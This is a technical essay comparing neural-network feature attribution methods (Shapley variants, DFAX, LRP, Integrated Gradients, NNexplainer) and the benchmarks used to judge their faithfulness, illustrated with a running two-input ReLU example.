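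In the copy example, x1 and x2 are always equal, so the model x1 + 100·(x1 − x2) gives the same output as f = x1 on every real example. Its interventional values at (1, 1) are 101 and −100, while its conditional values are still 0.5 and 0.5. The large values are correct for the formula, but they depend on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on census data in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values of the two networks were similar. Zero is a fair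 description of how the new network treats the entry for sex, but it doesn't mean that the network's decisions no longer differ between men and women.

Someone could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the mixtures that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations looked fair.

Frye and colleagues also generated artificial data in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. Each example had 20 features that normally all lay near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five lay near the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier, and the researchers checked whether those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level.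 Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional method failed because mixing examples created new outliers, which the detector then flagged. The conditional method had an advantage here because the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and did not have to estimate it.

In another experiment, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest on each subset of those features, 1,024 in all, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the first forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. This suggests that conditional values measure how informative a feature is, whether or not the model relies on it.

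Much of the other evidence in this dispute is circular. Janzing and colleagues compared interventional and conditional values in linear models with the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The interventional values came closer, but that quantity is itself the interventional value. Aas and colleagues extended KernelSHAP to correlated features and reported more accurate approximations to "the true Shapley values", by which they mean the conditional ones.

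Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because one option requires extra modelling of the data and the other requires impossible inputs. One compromise is to allow only plausible mixtures. Another classifier usually judges which mixtures are plausible, and *RelShap* (2026) warns that the explanation may depend on how good that classifier is.

The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including interventional, conditional and fixed-baseline ones. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. No version made them more accurate than they were with no explanation, but explanations made them more confident. No version scored best on all the automatic measures either.

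### Should explanations stay on the data?

Li and Ting go further than the critics of interventional values. They require attributions to rest on unmodified data, which excludes LIME. They also reject SHAP's mixtures, because they consider a model's behaviour outside its usual data irrelevant to most users. They accept that LIME and SHAP can help people understand a model across the whole input space, but see few practical uses for that.

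Their own method, DFAX, explains a classifier without running it on any altered input. It takes a dataset and the classifier's predictions for it, and gives each feature the score

density of the feature's value among examples with the same predicted class − its density among all other examples

A feature scores highly if its value is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere. For a film review that the classifier labelled positive, DFAX ranked "compelling" as the most important word, while DLIME ranked "real" highest.

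Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of text, images and tables. They replaced features with random values, most important first, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. They also did the reverse, restoring the most important features first.

| Method | Replacing features (lower is better) | Restoring features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
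| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 |

In another test, the half of the 314 genes that each method ranked lowest for each tumour sample was randomized. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 96% of samples with DFAX's rankings and 80% with DLIME's.

These differences are large, but the tests use the kind of artificial input that Li and Ting exclude from explanations. They reply that the rule covers how a method builds an explanation, not how researchers evaluate it. That is consistent, but if the model's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant, it is hard to see why that behaviour should decide which explanation is best.

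DFAX also scores each feature separately, so it can miss features the classifier uses and credit features it doesn't. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a classifier checks whether they are equal. Each feature's values are then equally common in the two classes, so DFAX gives both features a score of zero, although the prediction depends entirely on them. If x2 is instead a copy of x1 and the classifier uses only x1, DFAX gives them the same score. DFAX describes which values are typical of a predicted class, which need not be the values that produced the prediction.

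### Training data in the backward pass

Methods that read a network's gradients can use training data too. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, start from a linear model with two inputs:

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise

The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. The weight of −1 on x2 only cancels the noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is (4, 3) and gradient times input gives (4, −3), so most of each contribution is noise. The researchers consider this the wrong explanation, because x2 contains no information about the signal.

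Their method, PatternAttribution, uses training data to estimate how each input to a unit varies with that unit's output. For a linear unit, this "pattern" is

pattern = covariance of the input and the output / variance of the output

If signal and noise are independent, the pattern is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The backward pass then uses weight times pattern instead of the weight, which gives contributions of (1, 0). For ReLU units, the method calculates the pattern from the examples that activate the unit.

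Kindermans and colleagues tested PatternAttribution on VGG-16, an image classifier, by replacing small patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the patches ranked most important. The classifier's confidence fell much faster when PatternAttribution ranked the patches than when gradient times input did. A simpler version, which uses the same pattern for a unit whether it is on or off, did worse than gradient times input, so the method's performance depends heavily on how the patterns are estimated.

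PatternAttribution gives x2 no credit, even though raising x2 by 1 lowers the model's output by 1. Conditional Shapley values can do the opposite and credit a feature that the model ignores. Once the patterns are known, PatternAttribution's calculation is deterministic, but patterns estimated from different data would give different explanations for the same network.

Expected Gradients uses training data as reference points. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, designed it to avoid a weakness of Integrated Gradients, in which a feature that equals its reference value always gets zero. With an all-black reference image, for example, black pixels can never count as important. Expected Gradients averages over many reference points x′ from the data:

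EGi = E[(xi − x′i) · slope of f with respect to xi, at x′ + t·(x − x′)]

Expected Gradients is a sampling-based method because each sample uses a random training example x′ and a random t between 0 and 1. In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives (5, −1) with baseline (0, 0) and about (3.33, −1.33) with baseline (1, 3). If those two points are the background data, Expected Gradients converges to the average of these results, about (4.17, −1.17). Shapley values with the same background were (3.75, −0.75). The Expected Gradients attributions and the Shapley values each add up to 3, the prediction minus the average background output.

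On a benchmark with correlated artificial features, Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 measures. The margins were mostly small, such as 3.73 against 3.67, and many of the measures are variants of one another, so they are not 18 independent tests. Expected Gradients removes the need to choose a reference point, as Erion and colleagues say, but somebody still has to choose the background data. The method also uses unrealistic inputs, since most points on the line between two photographs are blends of both.

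## What does it mean to explain the model's own point of view?

In the running example, x2 has so far received contributions of 2, 1, 0, −0.75 and −1 to the same prediction. Which of these numbers gives the model's own point of view? A network has no literal point of view, and researchers use similar phrases to mean different things.

The closest equivalent to "the model's own point of view" is in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which describes a heatmap (an attribution drawn over an image) as always representing "the classifier's view". The heatmap is supposed to show what mattered for the classification, whether or not people would have looked at the same things. A classifier may rely on the background instead of the object, or on something missing, such as the gaps on the left that distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8.

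*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) uses "message-passing point of view" more narrowly, for methods such as LRP that follow the values units pass to each other. These methods can explain two classifiers differently even if the classifiers always make the same predictions.

### Computation, neighbourhood and use

A local explanation can describe the computation the network performed on this input, meaning which units were active and how much each passed on. It can describe how the output would change if the input's features changed slightly. Or it can describe how the model behaves on the inputs it receives in use, where some combinations of features are common and others never occur.

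A ReLU network's computation on an input is easy to confuse with its behaviour near that input because both have the same coefficients. At (2, 2), the formula 4·x1 + x2 − 6 describes both the arithmetic of the active units and the function's exact behaviour nearby. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) distinguishes the gradient from what it calls the "pullback", the coefficients that the network applied to its input. Like Golden's frozen maps, the pullback equals the gradient in a ReLU network but not in one with smooth gates, normalisation or attention. In the earlier Swish example, the unit multiplies its input by a gate of 0.88, but the function's slope at that point is 1.09.

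LRP-0 and Golden's frozen maps describe the model's computation on x. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME describe the function near x, over neighbourhoods of different widths. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed reference point also describe the function, but on inputs that may be far from x. DeepLIFT compares the computation on x with the computation on a reference point.

Conditional Shapley values and DFAX describe how the model behaves in use, which is roughly what "true to the data" meant. Interventional Shapley values are harder to classify because they describe the function on mixtures of real examples, and the data only partly determine that range of inputs.

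A method can be deterministic and use no data, yet still not describe the model's computation. Satkiewicz and colleagues found that pullbacks often produce noisy pictures, so they soften the gates during the backward pass. Suppose a unit's sum were normally distributed around its actual value z, with standard deviation σ. The unit would then be on with probability Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this probability can replace the ReLU's gate of 0 or 1.

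In the running example with σ = 1, the gates become 0.98 and 0.84, and the coefficients change from (4, 1) to (3.64, 0.71). Setting σ to 2.24 for the first unit and 1.41 for the second gives exactly SmoothGrad's coefficients, (3.15, 0.71). These two values are the standard deviations of the units' sums under SmoothGrad's noise of 1. The calculation draws no samples, but it still describes a neighbourhood of the input (2, 2) rather than the actual computation there, in which both gates were fully open.

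On two ReLU image classifiers, Satkiewicz and colleagues found that softened gates did better than ordinary gradients in every comparison on infidelity, a measure of how well an attribution predicts the effect of changing the image. One possible reason is that the gradient's exact coefficients are guaranteed to hold only until a unit switches on or off, and a large change to an image switches many units.

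### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

All three kinds of description can be faithful to the model, and none has to be plausible, meaning convincing to people. A faithful explanation reflects "the model's actual reasoning", a common informal definition that Madsen and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. The husky classifier relied on snow, which is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, so an explanation that highlighted the animal's face would be more plausible but unfaithful.

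Researchers often test heatmaps against boxes that people have drawn around objects. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues object that there is no guarantee, or even reason, that a model uses the same features as people. They also cite earlier work showing that the clear pictures produced by Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation reconstruct parts of the image instead of explaining the prediction. Satkiewicz and colleagues count the coherent appearance of their heatmaps as an important part of the evidence for their method, but this appearance is weak evidence of faithfulness, even though it is good evidence of plausibility.

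Madsen and colleagues replace the informal definition of faithfulness with two conditions. "Agreement" requires an attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output responds to a specified set of changes. "Validity" requires that training prepared the model for the changed inputs. So whether an attribution is faithful depends on which changes are specified.

The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose we use attributions to predict changes in the output, assuming that lowering a feature by some percentage removes the same percentage of its contribution:

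| Change to the input (2, 2) | Actual effect | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients from zero | Shapley values from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x1 by 5% | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Lower x2 by 5% | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Set x1 to zero | −4 | −8 | −5 | −4 |
| Set x2 to zero | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Set both to zero | −4 | −10 | −4 | −4 |

Gradient times input gives the exact effect of the small changes but the wrong effect for every removal. Shapley values give the wrong effect for the small changes. They give the right effect for every removal, but only because this network's features happen not to interact when each is either 2 or 0. Integrated Gradients gives the right effect only for setting both features to zero, the one change that completeness covers.

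The validity condition limits faithfulness to the kinds of input a model was trained on. Steerling-8B satisfies it for masked tokens because its training included them. The condition is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "faithful", since an attribution could predict exactly how a network responds to an unfamiliar input and still not satisfy it. This strictness is reasonable if the explanation should describe the model in use, but not if it should describe the function the model computes over all possible inputs.

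### NNexplainer: nothing beyond the weights?

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) makes one of the strongest claims for explaining a prediction from the model alone. It presents NNexplainer, a method for networks that use tabular data. According to Oh, the method needs only the trained weights and gives a unique, stable explanation that changes only if the model does.

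NNexplainer works forwards through the network:

1. Run the network on the input and record each unit's "transformation rate", its output divided by its weighted sum (or 0 if the sum is 0).
2. Place the feature values on the diagonal of a matrix, so that each feature has its own column.
3. At each layer, multiply the matrix by the layer's weights, then multiply each unit's row by its transformation rate.
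4. After the last layer, read off each feature's contribution to the output.

For a ReLU, the transformation rate is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The whole calculation is therefore

contributions = WL · D(L−1) · W(L−1) · ... · D1 · W1 · diag(x)

where diag(x) is the diagonal matrix of feature values. Apart from diag(x), this is the product that gave the coefficients of a linear region, so NNexplainer gives the same result as gradient times input and LRP-0. It multiplies the matrices starting from the input, while LRP-0 starts from the output. Oh compares NNexplainer with LIME and SHAP, but not with either of these much closer relatives.

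The equivalence depends on how the biases are handled, which the published algorithm does not specify. If the weighted sums include the biases, the contributions in the running example are (8, 2), which leaves out the constant of −6. If the sums exclude the biases but the units' outputs include them, the second unit has a sum of 4 and an output of 1, so its rate is 1/4. The contributions are then (5, −1), the same as DeepLIFT's with a reference of zero. The problem does not arise in a network without biases.

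Oh tested the method on the Boston housing data, which describe areas around Boston by 13 features, such as the crime rate and the average number of rooms per home. The network predicted an area's median house price with an average error of about $2,330. For one area, it predicted 29.06 thousand dollars. NNexplainer assigned the number of rooms a contribution of +71.67, the pupil-teacher ratio −24.98 and the share of older homes −13.05. All 13 contributions add up to 29.06, so either the network had no biases or the transformation rates include their effect.

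SHAP gave two of the features the opposite sign:

| | Value | NNexplainer | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| lstat (percentage of "lower status" residents) | 7.53 | −8.56 | +2.14 |
| indus (percentage of land used by non-retail business) | 2.18 | +0.542 | −1.02 |
| Starting point for the contributions | | 0 | 23.177 |

Oh warns that the two methods' numbers have different meanings. The difference comes largely from their reference points. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and a reference value, so two reference values give contributions of opposite sign when the feature's value lies between them.

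The decomposition and SHAP measure from different baselines. Oh scaled the features to run from 0 to 1, so zero stands for each feature's lowest value in the data. SHAP instead measures from an expected prediction of 23.177, which represents a typical area. In the Boston data, lstat has a minimum of 1.73 and an average of about 12.7, and this area's value is 7.53. A higher lstat lowers the predicted price, so 7.53 lowers the prediction compared with the minimum but raises it compared with the average. The indus value of 2.18 also lies between the minimum (0.46) and the average (about 11.1), but the network apparently predicts higher prices when indus is higher, so the signs are reversed.

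The reference points explain the signs of the contributions but not their sizes. If the network were linear, a contribution of −8.56 for being 5.8 points above the minimum would imply about +7.6 for being 5.1 points below the average, but SHAP gave only +2.14. Nonlinearity probably accounts for much of the gap, because gradient times input applies the slope at this one input all the way to zero, while SHAP uses the network's outputs for many other inputs.

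### The reference point hidden in the scaling

Oh's claim to need only the weights is true of the multiplication, but interpreting the result also requires the data, because zero stands for each feature's lowest value in the data. NNexplainer in effect compares the area with an imaginary one that combines the smallest homes, the least crime and the lowest share of low-status residents. This helps explain why rooms receive a contribution about two and a half times the predicted price.

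Shifting the features' scales moves this hidden reference point without changing any prediction. In the running example, let u1 = x1 − 1 and u2 = x2 − 1. The same network is then

f = relu(2·u1 − u2 + 1) + 2·relu(u1 + u2 − 1)

The input (2, 2) becomes (1, 1), but the output is still 4 and the gradient is still (4, 1). Gradient times input changes from (8, 2) to (4, 1), and the constant changes from −6 to −1. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a study in which such shifts did not change the results of methods based on plain gradients, but did change those of some attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

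One way to look for a neutral reference point is to require an output of zero there. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) calls such an input a root point. Contributions measured from a root point add up to the whole prediction. But a model usually has many root points. In the running example, (0, 0) and (1, 2) both give an output of zero, and Integrated Gradients gives contributions of (5, −1) from the first and (4, 0) from the second.

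Oh also proposes explaining other kinds of model by training a neural network to imitate them and applying NNexplainer to that network. On the housing data, the predictions of a network trained to imitate a random forest had a correlation of 0.97 with the forest's. NNexplainer gave the number of rooms a negative contribution in this network, but a positive one in the original network. Oh takes this to suggest that the forest predicts prices by different rules. That may be true, but the contributions come from the imitating network's calculations, not from the forest's. Another network that imitated the forest equally well could have given rooms a positive contribution.

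### One prediction, nine answers

For the running example at (2, 2), the methods give these results:

| What the numbers describe | Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each feature passed on through the active units | LRP-0, gradient times input | 8 | 2 |
| Slopes at (2, 2) | Gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Average slopes under noise of 1 | SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 3.15 | 0.71 |
| A linear fit to copies with features reset to 1 | LIME, width 1 | 3.46 | 0.46 |
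| The change along the line from (0, 0) | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 5 | −1 |
| The change along the line from (1, 1) | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 3 | 0 |
| The effect of switching features from 0 to 2, averaged over orders | Shapley values | 4 | 0 |
| The same, starting from (0, 0) and (1, 3) | Interventional Shapley values | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| What each value reveals about the output, given the data (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 2) | Conditional Shapley values | 1 | 1 |

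The sign of x2 in the gradient-based rows depends on the share of the range where the second unit is on. On the line from (1, 1), the unit is off for exactly half the length, so the slopes of −1 and +1 cancel.

The conditional values would be equal under any model, because each value in the input appears only once in those data. All nine rows are correct for what they describe, but "x2 contributed −1" is incomplete without that description.

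### Should the same function always get the same explanation?

Implementation invariance is easy to defend if the goal is to explain the function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to a network's internal workings. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without this property, attributions may encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure.

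Adding two identical units to the running example shows the danger. Each computes relu(x2), and they connect to the output with weights of 10 and −10. They cancel out for every input, so the function is the same. LRP's z+ rule, which is the limit of the γ-rule as γ grows, passes relevance only to inputs that raised a unit's sum. In the original network, it gives 3 to x1 and 1 to x2. In the new one, most of the relevance goes to the added unit with the positive weight, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 3.5.

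*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a similar construction for VGG19, an image classifier. In the test, some regions of the image had no connection to the output. Adding neurons whose effects cancelled out did not change the function, but it led the z+ rule to assign nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

If the goal is to explain the computation, sensitivity to the implementation could be a merit. The two versions of the running example perform different computations. At (2, 2), the added units send +20 and −20 to the output, so an engineer who deleted the first unit to save memory would change the output from 4 to −16. The gradient cannot reveal this risk because it is the same for both versions. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* acknowledges that methods that follow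 the messages depend on the network's structure by design.

But a method's answer can change with the implementation and still describe the computation inaccurately. The z+ rule counts the +20 and ignores the −20. LRP-0 follows both messages, which cancel out, and still gives (8, 2). In the product x1·x2·x3 that You and colleagues analysed, AttnLRP gives the factor the network multiplies in last twice as much credit as each of the others. The order of multiplication is part of the computation, but it doesn't justify doubling a feature's credit.

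Canonization rewrites a network into a standard form before LRP is applied, for instance by merging a normalisation layer into the linear layer next to it. This suggests that some details of the implementation are only a nuisance, and that not every LRP message matters.

For a rejected loan applicant, implementation invariance seems right, because two networks that give the same output for every possible application treat applicants identically. An engineer who plans to edit a network, however, needs to know its internal structure. A list of contributions from input features conveys that structure poorly, since the +20 and −20 both come from x2. An attribution to individual units, or a graph of the steps between them, would show the engineer much more.

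### Is there an attribution to discover?

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, doubt that most models have attributions of their own. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate feature contributions as if the model already contained them, but ordinary networks are not designed to produce any. They therefore regard explanations made after the fact as rationalisations. They also criticise gradients, which they call by-products of the computation rather than building blocks of the prediction.

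Their alternative is a network, called a PiNet, that first computes a coefficient for each feature and then predicts

output = constant + sum of coefficient × feature

A ReLU network also satisfies this equation within a linear region, with its slopes as the coefficients. But a PiNet is designed to calculate the coefficients as a step in making its prediction.

That makes the last step transparent, but the coefficients come from a neural network that is as hard to understand as any other. An explanation can construct the prediction exactly and still tell people little about what mattered in the input. For example, a PiNet could compute x1·x2 by giving x1 a coefficient equal to x2 and x2 a coefficient of zero, and its explanation would then credit x1 alone. Lobet and Chiaromonte found a related problem in experiments with artificial images of shapes, where one version of the PiNet classified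 the images accurately but its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. They solved this by changing the part of the network that computes the coefficients.

Sarpong and Commey claim that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each method involves at least one of five choices, often implicitly. These choices, which determine what an attribution means, are the value function, the reference point, the path between the reference point and the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network.

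The claim holds for methods that divide an output among features, including NNexplainer. It does not apply in the same way to the formula 4·x1 + x2 − 6 and the conditions under which it holds. Together, these describe the running example exactly around (2, 2), without a reference point, path or altered inputs. To turn this description into an attribution, somebody still has to decide what to measure the features from and what to do with the −6.

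Sarpong and Commey add that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which properties one prefers. But once someone has chosen Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, (5, −1) is the correct answer for the running example, and the (4.8, −1.2) from a five-point approximation is wrong.

Some assumptions are easier to check than others. A reference point of zero may be a poor choice, but anyone can see it, repeat the calculation and try another. Conditional Shapley values depend on an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is much harder to check. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. In the housing example, it would have helped to state that one set of contributions started from the lowest value of every feature and the other from an average prediction.

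## Which kind of explanation is more faithful to the model?

A random forest gave a two-year-old boy travelling second class on the Titanic a 96% chance of survival. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explained this prediction with both LIME and SHAP:

| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

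For every feature, the methods disagree about whether it raises or lowers the predicted chance. One likely reason is that the effect of ticket class depends on age. Adding the class before the age lowers the predicted chance by 7 percentage points, while adding it after the age raises the chance by 48. LIME and SHAP each combine such effects into a single number for the class, but in different ways.

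Each explanation could still be accurate about its own neighbourhood. Researchers test attributions indirectly because nobody has a list of the forest's true contributions to check them against.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

The most common test is deletion, which means removing the top-ranked features first and measuring how fast the output falls. The experiments on DLBacktrace, AttnLRP and DFAX use this test.

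A deletion test assumes that the replacement value makes a feature absent, and that the model's output on the altered input shows how it processed the original. The test also checks only the order of the features. Of the nine attributions listed earlier for the running example, eight rank x1 above x2 and one has a tie. A deletion test would give those eight the same score, although they differ on whether x2 raised the output.

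The value used to replace hidden pixels can reverse the result. Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested five methods on 100 photographs with MobileNet, an image classifier. At many cut-offs, they compared the classifier's accuracy when given only a method's top-ranked pixels with its accuracy when given only the bottom-ranked ones. The resulting score is near 1 if the ranking separates useful pixels from useless ones and 0 if it does not.

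| Method | Removed pixels set to zero | Removed pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| LRP | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| One-step Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions, ranked first when removed pixels were set to zero and last when they were blurred. Oliva and Lago-Fernández explain that zeroing scattered pixels fills the picture with sharp specks, which disrupt the classifier even if the pixels were unimportant. Removing a whole region creates fewer edges.

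Blurring avoids the specks but may introduce its own bias. One-step Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient at x by the distance from the reference point, so it equals gradient times input when the reference point is zero. The two methods tie in the first column but differ by 0.27 in the second, so the reference point must have changed with the test, presumably to the blurred image. Part of the improvement comes from measuring contributions against the same image the test uses as a replacement.

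### Tests that favour their own kind

Infidelity measures more than the order. It makes random changes to the input and compares the actual effect on the output with the effect that the attribution predicts:

infidelity = average of (actual change − predicted change)²

Somebody has to choose the changes, and this choice can decide the winner. Applying the formula to the changes tabulated earlier for the running example gives:

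| Changes tested | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients from zero | Shapley values from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering one feature by 5% | 0 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Removing one or both features | 18.7 | 0.67 | 0 |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument for why this happens. For any test of this form, some attribution has the lowest possible error, and the procedure that finds it is an explanation method. If the test adds normally distributed noise and squares the errors, that method is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the test replaces features with their averages, with suitable weights, that method is SHAP.

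In the running example, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the attribution (3.15, 0.71) has the lowest possible infidelity. SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give this attribution for the same noise, while the plain gradient, (4, 1), has an infidelity about 0.8 higher. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the gradient's infidelity is nearly zero. A low infidelity score is therefore good evidence that an attribution predicts the effect of one kind of change, but little evidence about other kinds.

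*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* found the same pattern on 32 datasets. The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the prediction. One of the study's measures, the faithfulness estimate, also replaces features, and scores how well the changes in the prediction match the attributions on a scale from −1 to 1.

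Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1. For samples that every model classified correctly, its averages for groups of similarly accurate models ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. The researchers attribute the near-perfect scores to the method's similarity to the measure. On selectivity, a second measure that removes features cumulatively, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04 within any group. Most of feature ablation's lead therefore seems to come from the choice of measure.

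LIME's low scores may have a similar cause. The study ran LIME with small random noise, which yields slopes, but the faithfulness estimate tests contributions. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that, with the same model and samples, multiplying LIME's coefficients by the feature values raised its score on a loan dataset from −0.21 to 0.57, the highest of any method there.

### Avoiding artificial inputs

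A classifier may lose confidence in an altered image because the image is unlike its training data, not because important evidence is gone. One remedy is to retrain the model on altered data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues introduced a test that does this, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes each example's top-ranked features, trains a new model, and measures how much accuracy falls. Many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings.

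Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR wrongly tests whether a method finds everything useful for the task, rather than what this model used. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1 and the model uses only x1. An accurate explanation ranks x1 first, but once x1 is removed, the retrained model can use x2 instead, and accuracy does not fall.

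Negative attributions cause another problem for ROAR. An image patch that supports the correct class weakly and a rival class strongly may receive a negative attribution for the correct class. ROAR removes the parts of the image with the highest attributions first, so this patch stays in place and the retrained model can learn to recognise the correct class from it.

Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. To stay close to the original model, they retrain only its final layer. Retraining reduces the influence of strange inputs, but the altered images still pass through the original earlier layers.

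Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs altogether. Their measure, AXE, treats an explanation as good if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict what the model does:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for a prediction.
2. Find the k examples in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's prediction from its predictions for those examples.
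4. Repeat for every prediction and report the share of correct guesses.

Model owners can manipulate explanations of both kinds, and Rawal and colleagues used this to test their measure, AXE. They built ten test cases from models that based their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race, but had been altered to hide this from LIME or SHAP. A good measure should score explanations that highlight the protected attribute above those that highlight a decoy. AXE did so in all ten cases, while two measures that add noise to features together failed in 10 of their 20 comparisons.

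This is strong evidence that noise-based measures can miss the same problems as the methods they test. It is weaker evidence for AXE in general, because AXE was designed for models that behave differently on real and artificial inputs, as the models in this test did. Like DFAX, AXE cannot tell a feature that the model uses from an exact copy that the model ignores.

### Networks with a known answer

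Another approach is to build a network by hand, so that its workings are known. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares this to unit tests in software, which check one small behaviour at a time. In one of its networks, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a yes-or-no feature, much as the importance of salary for a credit score might depend on age. In another, some features have no effect on the predicted probabilities, so an explanation should give them no credit. The tests have exposed an inconsistency in a popular explanation library.

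Knowing the network does not always determine the right attribution. We know every weight of the running example and still have nine answers for it. Lee and colleagues include a test in which a feature's value is zero but matters for the prediction, as a heart rate of zero would. They think a method should ideally give such a feature some credit, but methods that measure from zero, such as gradient times input, cannot. Failing this test shows that zero was a poor reference point for heart rate, though the methods may still have calculated their attributions correctly. For networks that compute arbitrary logical formulas, the benchmark specifies no correct attribution and uses the infidelity metric instead.

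### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a more basic check, which is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and compare the attributions before and after. An attribution that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. The plain gradient passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed, even though its clear pictures had looked convincing.

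The check can rule out some bad methods, but others can still pass it. For example, if we reversed the sign of every number in the gradient, the result would still change with the weights and so pass, even though every number would be wrong.

Sixt and colleagues explained many of the failures mathematically in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). They proved that some rules for passing relevance backwards lose almost all information about a network's later layers. One is Deep Taylor Decomposition, which uses LRP's z+ rule, so it never passes back negative relevance.

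A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to one unit below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, it spreads as follows:

(1, 0) → (0.67, 0.33) → (0.56, 0.44) → (0.52, 0.48) → (0.51, 0.49)

If the relevance starts at the second unit, it becomes (0.49, 0.51) four layers later. If the two units at the top stood for "cat" and "dog", the explanations for the two classes would be almost identical. The product of many matrices of positive numbers approaches rank 1, so the later layers affect only the overall size of the heatmap.

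Negative contributions can prevent this collapse. LRP-0 keeps them, and it does not converge in this way because it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks. Of the modified backward rules tested, only DeepLIFT did not converge. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as passing the randomisation check, which can be true of LRP-0 but should not be assumed of every LRP rule.

An explanation can come from the model alone and still ignore much of it. This is true of the z+ rule, which is deterministic and uses only the network and the input.

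### Benchmarks that run both kinds

Oliva and Lago-Fernández also compared methods on simpler ReLU networks. On the loan data, the main methods' scores differed too little to matter: 0.54 for gradient times input and LRP, 0.55 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.57 for LIME times input. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients scored 0.95 and gradient times input scored 0.91, but LIME times input scored only 0.39.

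They conclude that methods like LIME and SHAP give worse explanations as the number of features grows. Their results support this for LIME, at least with the settings they used. They left SHAP out of every task except the loans because it took too much computation, so they did not test its quality on larger inputs. Model-only methods also had failures. When sigmoid units replaced ReLUs, LRP scored 0.08 on the loan data, while gradient times input scored 0.65.

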